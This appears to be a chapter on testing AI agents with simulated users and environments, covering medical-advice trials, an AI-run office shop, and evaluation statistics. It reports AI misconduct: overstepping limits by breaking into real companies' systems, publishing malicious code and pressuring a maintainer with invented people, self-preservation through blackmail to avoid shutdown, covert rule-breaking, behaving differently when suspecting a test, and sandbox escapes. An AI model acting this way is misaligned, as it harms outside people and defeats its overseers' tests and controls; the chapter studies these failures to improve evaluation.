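A mistake in a τ-bench conversation might deny a simulated customer a refund. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied a more serious use, medical advice. Doctors working with the team at Oxford wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. A separate group of doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms in each scenario.

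The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants had to choose a response and name the conditions they thought relevant.

The team also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Finally, they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. GPT-4o received the scenario, was told that it had no medical knowledge, and had to consult one of the three models before answering.

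| Who consulted the model | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model read the scenario itself) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Members of the public | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

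Information was lost in both directions between people and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important, and only seven of those people added symptoms later. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but people often did not include it in their answers. The models also suggested wrong conditions, and people had trouble telling which suggestions were right. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

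The simulated patients revealed only part of the problem. Success at naming a condition fell from 94.9% when the model read the scenario to 60.7% when it had to learn the details through conversation. This was little more than half of the fall with real people, and success at choosing a response did not fall in the simulation.

The simulation was even worse at showing which scenarios would cause trouble. When simulated patients using GPT-4o scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another at choosing a response, real people scored only about three points higher. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to real people's scores. The simulated patients were also far too consistent, more like one person asked ten times than ten different people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose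 the wrong one.

The participants were not actually ill, and the experiment took place in 2024 with models that are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but are unsure whether people will get better results from them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about today's medical chatbots. It is stronger evidence about testing chatbots with simulated patients, because anyone who relied on them in 2024 would have expected the public to do much better than it did.

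### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, created Vending-Bench to see whether a language model could run a small business over a long period. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee for a simulated vending machine. In the original version, a formula calculated customers' purchases from factors such as price and weather, and the customers never sent messages. Andon Labs reported in 2025 that the better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered.

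Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes how Andon Labs and Anthropic tried the idea with real customers. For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Staff restocked the shop and chatted with the model, nicknamed Claudius, over the company's messaging system.

Some of Claudius's failures resembled the simulated breakdowns. It told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody had persuaded it to do any of this, and Anthropic could not fully explain it.

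Other failures depended on the customers. Staff persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes and reduce prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, which started a fashion for metal cubes that Claudius sold at a loss. When somebody pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced that it would end discounts, then brought them back within days. Customers who buy according to a formula cannot start a fashion or ask for a discount, so the simulated business could not have revealed these weaknesses.

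Anthropic's December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend*, covers a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software for keeping track of customers, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare. Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most useful changes.

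A second model, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The two models sometimes messaged each other all night about "eternal transcendence". This failure also arose without customers, and it closely resembles the endless exchanges in Vending-Bench.

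The staff grew tired of asking for discounts and tried other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both models were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In a vote to name the chief executive, someone convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg". The name then became "Big Mihir", after a member of staff, and Claudius announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive.

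Anthropic concluded that simulations "only get you so far". After the first phase, it would be careless to build a simulated shop without customers who haggle, but it is much less likely that anyone would have thought to include the onions.

These stories do not show how often an ordinary shop would run into trouble. Many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the model, and in the second phase the company also invited *Wall Street Journal* reporters to try, so some customers were more like KataGo's attackers than ordinary shoppers. Anthropic also did not publish a simulation with the same models and tools, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement in the second phase a simulator would have predicted.

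### Whether rankings survive

The best argument for simulated users is that developers often want to know quickly which of two agents is better, and don't need an exact success rate. Simulated users are cheap and available at any hour, and developers can test every agent with the same ones. In Dou and colleagues' study, a tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents with their best simulated user and $5.33 with a person.

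People also disagree with each other about how good an assistant is. In that study, two people who had worked with the same assistant on the same maths problem gave it different ratings 85% of the time. A trial with a handful of people can therefore easily rank two assistants in the wrong order.

If a simulated user raised every agent's success rate by 14 points, the ranking would stay the same; it changes only if some agents benefit more than others. Suppose agent A succeeds with 85% of customers who give full details at once and 45% of those who don't, while agent B, which is better at asking questions, succeeds with 80% and 65%. If nine in ten simulated customers give full details, A succeeds with 81% of them and B with 78.5%. If only half of real customers do, B succeeds with 72.5% and A with 65%.

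Dou and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much this matters. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine language models for help with maths problems or writing documents, then rated the conversations. A simulated user repeated the conversations, and another model rated the results. The researchers grouped the ratings by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type. They then measured how well the order of the groups in the human ratings matched their order in the model's ratings, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

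With basic instructions, agreement was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulated user also received a profile of the person it was replacing, including how long their messages were and how they gave feedback. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about four out of five pairs come out in the right order at 0.77, compared with a little under three out of four at 0.61.

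This is a useful level of agreement, but the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulated users were supposed to reproduce. A developer testing a new product does not have those conversations yet. The ranking of the document assistants may also have been a weak test of the simulation, because people gave most of them similar ratings and only two small models stood out as worse.

The other studies offer limited evidence about how agents rank. Zhou and colleagues found that the order of five simulated customers stayed largely the same when they changed the agent, but this ranks the simulators rather than the agents. Neither they nor Seshadri and colleagues had people test several agents. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o chose the right response 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 when the models read the scenarios themselves. When people used the models, that lead almost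 disappeared, and neither model's users did significantly better than the control group.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then checking the ranking with real people on a smaller set of tasks. The closer the agents are, the more checking is needed. Dou and colleagues used their best simulated users to rate 18 assistants on a ten-point scale. For maths tutoring, GPT-5 scored 8.89, GPT-4.1 scored 8.87 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.48. A method that puts about one pair in five in the wrong order is good enough for rejecting the Llama model, but not for choosing between the other two.

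## Systems that misjudge whether their surroundings are real

A simulated customer who writes long, polite paragraphs makes an agent's job easier and may also reveal that the conversation is a test. An agent that notices this may behave differently than it would with a real customer. Evaluation awareness is a system's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Systems can also mistake a real setting for a test, as several models did in 2026 when they treated real companies' computers as part of an exercise.

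Researchers can observe only what a model writes about its surroundings and what it does in them, and the two don't always match. Saying that a model "believes" its surroundings are real or simulated is a convenient shorthand.

### What a test measures when behaviour depends on belief

Let q be the chance that a model takes a test for a real situation, a its rate of bad actions when it does, and b its rate when it does not. Then

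measured rate = q·a + (1 − q)·b.

Suppose a model mistakes one test in five for real use (q = 0.2), and behaves badly in 5% of those tests and 1% of the others. The measured rate of bad behaviour is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8%. In real use, the rate is 5% if the model always recognises that the situation is real. Running more tests would only make the 1.8% estimate more precise.

Improvements are also hard to interpret. If the next version of the model mistakes only one test in twenty for real use, but a and b stay the same, the measured rate falls to 1.2%. This looks like a one-third reduction in bad behaviour, although the model is as likely as before to behave badly in real use.

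A model may misjudge real use too. If r is the chance that it takes real use for real, its rate of bad actions in use is r·a + (1 − r)·b, which differs from the measured rate by

(r − q)(a − b).

A model will behave the same way in tests and in real use if it is equally likely to believe that either is real, or if its behaviour doesn't depend on what it believes. Otherwise, the direction of the error depends on how the model's beliefs affect its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. If a model thinks anything is allowed in a simulation, it will look more dangerous in tests than in ordinary use, but it can do serious harm if it ever mistakes the real world for a simulation.

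### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* contains a well-known example of the first kind. The researchers gave models from several companies control of a fictional business's email account. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from every major developer in the study sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

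In one version, the instructions told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was in a test. At these rates, a model that judged one run in ten to be real would have a measured blackmail rate of about 11%.

The comparison does not prove that the belief caused the blackmail. The researchers did not assign beliefs to the model at random, so something else in its reasoning could have led it both to call the situation real and to make the threat. The figures also do not predict how often blackmail would occur in an office, because the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid the shutdown. A 2026 follow-up from Anthropic reported four other kinds of misconduct in simulations, including helping with fraud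 and secretly changing code, and described them as early warning signs.

Later in 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI ran an experiment that came closer to separating cause from effect. They trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from the user or secretly breaking a rule. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested. When the researchers altered this written reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned a test and more common if it did not.

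Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a lower q. But a measured rate always lies between a and b, so evaluation awareness alone could have reduced o3's rate to 0.4% only if the original o3's rate was already 0.4% or lower when it recognised a test.

### Real companies mistaken for an exercise

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, a model has to break into a mock company's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three of the company's models had entered the real systems of three organisations during such exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the machines connected.

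Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 earlier runs after OpenAI reported that its own models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

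| Model | What it took the real systems to be | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | It used up its allowance of text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | A sealed copy of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |

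Opus 4.7 could not find the flag in its mock target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It copied user records and deleted an account. When Anthropic later replayed the run and interrupted it with questions, the model said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to enter the company's system 75% of the time. It withdrew the claim of permission every time the researchers asked who had granted it. The model was mistaken about who had agreed to the exercise, and a perfect ability to tell real computers from simulated ones would not have corrected that mistake.

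Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a real public registry, expecting the mock company to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it instead. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that were checking new packages. One system leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's database.

Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections, and partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The date probably seemed wrong because a model's training data ends some time before people use the model. But a clue helps to distinguish two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and a model that allowed for the age of its training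 data would have expected this date whether the internet was real or simulated.

The research model's exercise became impossible when its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a replica. It mistook neighbouring computers for other competitors' targets and broke into one. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company outside the exercise and stopped.

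### From an operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. The models had false information and, "arguably reasonably", believed it. Outside experts were harsher about the operational failure. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said many people in his field would see the mistake as "sloppy" (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

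By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed both operational security and the models' conduct. In the September assessment, it withdrew part of the July account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now identified two faults: biased reasoning about whether the systems were real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish the task.

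The best evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased is that fresh copies of the model, which were not trying to complete the task, judged the same clues differently. The researchers gave each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The fresh copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly done so for about 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

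This comparison is slightly unfair to the original model, which had been told that it was in a simulation and had some reason to interpret ambiguous clues that way. It is harder to excuse how the model's answers changed during the run. The researchers paused replays of the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to its plan, up to about 88% of the answers said they might. By the time it published the package, the share was close to zero, although it had by then collected much more evidence that the internet was real.

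The researchers also added signs that the system was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to adopt its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

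The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic mentioned in July as a reason for cautious optimism, looks less reassuring after similar tests. When the researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions depended on each other, it might have continued much longer. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

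Training may have encouraged models to assume they are in a simulation. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so a model that assumes this during training is usually right. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's credit card without clear permission and justified this by noting that it was in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. Anthropic found similar excuses for bad behaviour in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes. The excuses became rarer as training went on, which suggests that training was not steadily rewarding them. Anthropic has not found a definite cause.

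Anthropic found that one of its decisions had probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. Staff found the other version more usable, and the company chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out this practice a mistake.

Anthropic was investigating its own product. It has also engaged METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

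### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, but without the false statement about internet access. Its testers had deliberately connected the models to the internet so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

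In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control of Rogue Hacker*, the model had at first rejected one approach because causing real harm was "completely off the table". It then wavered over whether it was in a simulation, eventually wrote that the consequences were real, and continued.

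AISI found no real-world harm from this, but could not say how far the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. It also found that in some runs, a mistake in the test's instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve within its limits. This can't fully explain why the model overstepped, because it also did so in some runs where it had everything it needed.

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident on 23 October. AISI's, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test as a full simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its human targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems,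 though less prominently.

The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite* reports that the team edited the model's summary of its work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the model attacked as often as before. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement stopped Mythos 5 from continuing by its original route. The tests used different incidents, but the position of the information may also matter. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems were part of the exercise, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A fact in a summary of earlier work may also have less effect as the model takes more turns.

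AISI designed and ran the test, so its investigation is independent of Anthropic but not of the incident. Both organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine runs in which Mythos 5 overstepped. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models.

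### Making tests harder to recognise

These incidents led Anthropic to test other models in similar situations. It used an automated auditor, a model that plays the user and generates the surroundings as the test goes on. In one scenario, the tested model could reach the flag only by going outside the permitted systems to a simulated internet, which the auditor tried to make realistic. In another, it could not finish an ordinary programming task without leaving its sandbox.

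| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. But in the hacking exercise they did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the results are better evidence of a recovery from one unusually bad model than of steady progress.

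In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had stated that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Mythos 5 usually treated everything as simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and decided that the people were bots or actors. These statements were correct, which makes the results hard to interpret. A language model wrote the auditor's human characters, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way. It also notes that a model acting on a justified conclusion is less worrying than one inventing an excuse.

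The exercise mostly measured b in the formula, but the danger in real use also depends on how often a model mistakes real systems for simulated ones. Opus 5 acted harmfully in 31% of the runs, always after calling something fake, so its b in this scenario must be at least 31%. If it mistook real systems for simulated ones in 1% of similar tasks in real use, and then behaved as it did in the test, at least 0.3% of those tasks would end in serious harm. The figure for ordinary work is probably lower, because the auditor was deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.

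Replaying records of real incidents can also make a test realistic, because the earlier evidence in those records came from the real internet. In replays that started just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Opus 5 declined to continue every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5 itself. But Opus 5 almost never declined in replays that started at the point where the research model had begun to attack its neighbours. Most of these replays lasted only one turn, and each newer model was continuing another model's actions, which it might not have chosen itself.

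XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code on* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the tests. Anthropic has some evidence for training. After it gave a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 more practice at respecting limits, the copy's average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Those scores also came from simulated tests, so they don't rule out the possibility that the models recognised the tests.

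### Acting as if the surroundings might be real

A system that can't tell whether its surroundings are real can still consider what is at stake. Let p be the chance that they are real, G the value of success if they are simulated, and H the harm if they are not. Going ahead makes sense only if (1 − p)·G is greater than p·H, which means that p must be less than

G / (G + H).

If breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as missing a flag, a model should proceed only if the chance that its target is real is below about 0.1%. At one point in the replays, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to 1 to 2% "or less" and continued. Even 1% is ten times the limit. The rule works only if the model estimates this chance honestly. Otherwise, it can always lower its estimate until the rule allows the action it prefers.

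The rule causes a problem when a test is meant to measure ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking exercises but stops in a third of them because the targets might be real. It will score 40%, and its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. Testers cannot just tell the model that nothing is real, because Anthropic gave that assurance in its prompts and it was false.

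A model that checks whether an action is authorised avoids part of this problem, because it can attack a named practice target without deciding whether the target is real. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model accessed the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed a long-established business hardly changed this rate. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic's original prompts did not list which systems were part of the exercise. A clear list would probably have helped, although the fading effect of the reminders suggests that a model may need the list repeated during a long run.

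Models also need a way to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise eight times, but the command for doing so did not work. When Anthropic gave the research model a working exit for tasks that had become impossible, the model used it in every replay, soon after its target shut down. Testers lose little by offering an exit, since a run with a broken target can't measure ability.

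Tests of conduct, as opposed to ability, would benefit if models acted as though their surroundings might be real. If a model behaves equally well whether or not it thinks its surroundings are real, the rate measured in tests is right even if the model recognises every test. This is a reason to take bad behaviour in simulations seriously, as Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, even when the model has written that nobody real is involved. Such statements can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning.

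Testers still can't rely on the model's caution to keep a test safe. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident and had resumed most of its testing by early October, with closer monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those limits protect outsiders whom a model might mistake for part of an exercise, but they also remove some tools a real attacker would have and may make it easier for a model to tell that it is in a test.

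## How much a simulated record proves about reliability

Suppose a robot carries a tray of glasses across a real kitchen 300 times and never drops it. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a robot that drops one tray in 100 has a 5% chance of completing 300 trips without a drop. In general, a system that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about that value. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

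Small experiments are weak evidence of reliability. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most robotics studies base their success rates on about 20 to 40 real trials. Thirty trials without a failure show only that the robot probably fails less than 10% of the time.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble future use, that they are independent of each other, and that the system stays the same. The first assumption fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, or if researchers tidy the kitchen before every trip.

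### Hundreds of millions of miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the 2013 death rate for human driving in the United States, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

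That requirement assumes nobody dies during the test. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Safer cars are also harder to assess, because halving the death rate doubles the distance needed to observe the same number of deaths.

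Less serious events are much easier to measure. Police and insurers record far more injuries than deaths, about 77 per 100 million miles in the same data, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches the human injury rate. A company can therefore have good evidence about injuries long before it has good evidence about deaths.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message from the computer scientist Lorenzo Strigini, who agrees with the RAND conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is accident-free driving. He points out that the calculation also assumes that the car and the way it is used don't change. Companies often update their software and move into new cities, so the miles in a record come from several different systems.

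### What testing cannot show

Strigini had worked on a harder version of this problem decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the one for critical systems in airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

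t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, an observer would need to watch it run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as a test goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, a model estimated that the system would run for 289 units on average before the next failure. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, the estimate was 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, while the rest take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability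 less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to rule this out by testing is to run the program for a long time again.

An observer could start with other evidence, such as the developer's past successes. If a company's last ten products were all reliable enough, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will be is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining one-in-twelve chance that it falls short is far too high when the requirement is no more than one failure per billion hours. Mathematical proof doesn't remove the doubt either, because it covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

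Very reliable systems do exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people learned how reliable the switches were from many copies in real use, and could not have shown it beforehand.

### Why more simulated runs leave the problem in place

A computer can simulate a billion miles of driving without hurting anyone. The 3/n rule applies to these simulated trials, but it puts an upper limit only on the failure rate in the simulator.

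Let c be the share of real situations that the simulator cannot produce, f the failure rate in those situations, and s the failure rate in the situations it can produce. Then

real failure rate = (1 − c)·s + c·f.

Suppose a system fails in one in a million simulated situations, and the simulator is perfectly accurate for the situations it covers. If 0.1% of real situations fall outside that coverage and the system fails in 20% of those, they add a failure rate of 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The system's real failure rate is then about 200 times its simulated one. Another year of simulation might show that the simulated rate is only one in ten million, but the real rate would still be about one in 5,000.

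The calculation requires a value for c, which engineers cannot get from the simulator. They could instead take a random sample of real situations and check whether the simulator can reproduce each one. The 3/n rule applies again, so they would need 3,000 real situations without an exception to show that c is below 0.1%, and 3 million to show that it is below one in a million. The rarer unlisted events are, the more real experience it takes to find out how often they happen, which is the statistical form of the problem of large worlds.

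Testers also tend to choose difficult situations deliberately, which finds faults quickly but makes the failure rate hard to interpret. If a simulated car fails in 2% of cases where another driver cuts in sharply, its real failure rate depends on how often drivers do that. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows that neither chosen scenarios nor ordinary driving is always better at making a car safer. Chosen scenarios work better if the fault appears only in a situation that is rare on the road. If the fault appears in a common situation, ordinary driving works better, because testers who divide their effort equally among many scenarios spend most of it on other situations.

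### Sampling error and simulator bias

A simulator's estimate of a system's failure rate can be wrong even for the situations the simulator covers. Zhao and colleagues divide the difference between a simulated estimate and a real one into sampling error in the simulation, sampling error in the real tests, and the simulator's bias. More simulated runs reduce the first and more real tests reduce the second, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

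In an example with invented figures, a developer wants 95% confidence that a car's simulated and real near-miss rates differ by less than 2 percentage points.

| Test | Near misses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real roads | 17 in 500 scenarios | 3.4% |
| First simulation | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% |
| Same simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% |
| Improved simulator, many more runs | 1,415 in 50,000 | 2.83% |

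The first simulation gives only 83% confidence. Doubling the number of runs raises this to 91%, which is still not enough. Most of that gain comes from a change in the simulated rate, which could easily have moved in the opposite direction. The improved simulator passes, and the developer then runs it 50,000 times.

The large run gives a narrow 95% range, about 2.7% to 3.0%, but only for the simulated rate. The 500 real scenarios give a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, and their best estimate, 3.4%, lies outside the simulated range. A reader who saw only the last row would be far too confident about the real rate.

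Rare failures make a simulator harder to check against real driving. If a car has no crashes in 500 real scenarios and none in 50,000 simulated ones, the two records agree, but the real crash rate could be as high as 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that passing such a comparison does not prove a simulator faithful, and that developers also need evidence about its physics and how it was built. They add that missing real hazards is more serious than producing false crashes, because missed hazards can get people killed, while false crashes waste engineers' time.

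### Checking a simulator against a robot

Many developers need only to know which of two policies is better. In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues tested whether simulator results could show this. The task was to drive a small wheeled robot to a given point in an unfamiliar room. The researchers scanned a real laboratory and its obstacles to make a virtual copy. They ran nine navigation policies in both and calculated the correlation between simulated and real performance, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

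With the simulator settings used in a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. The correlation was 0.603 for a score that also rewarded short routes, but on that score 9 of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in reality. The competition's winner might therefore not have won on a real robot.

Much of the trouble came from the way the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them. Some policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts through places where the real robot could not fit. The real robot stopped when it hit a wall. With sliding and a few other settings changed, the correlation for success rose to 0.844 and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5.

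This was a large gain for a small change, but the researchers chose the settings to get a good match in one laboratory with one robot. The match could be worse in another building. A high correlation also doesn't show how high the failure rate is, because it ignores any advantage that the simulator gives every policy equally.

Engineers can also check a simulator without running new real trials. They take a recording of a real robot, feed the same commands to the simulated one, and measure how far its motion diverges from the recording. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend this when real tests would be too dangerous or expensive. However, a replay leaves out feedback, which let the pole controller work despite its simulator's error. A large replay error therefore suggests a problem with the simulator but doesn't show that a policy will fail.

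### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues combine the two kinds of trial. They pick real set-ups at random, with different objects and starting positions, and copy each into a simulator. The robot attempts all of them in simulation and a few of them in reality. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials.

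Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. It then tries 50 other set-ups both in the simulator and in reality, and succeeds in 78% of the simulated runs and 60% of the real ones. The simulated rate is 18 points too high, so the corrected estimate of the robot's real-world success rate is 62%.

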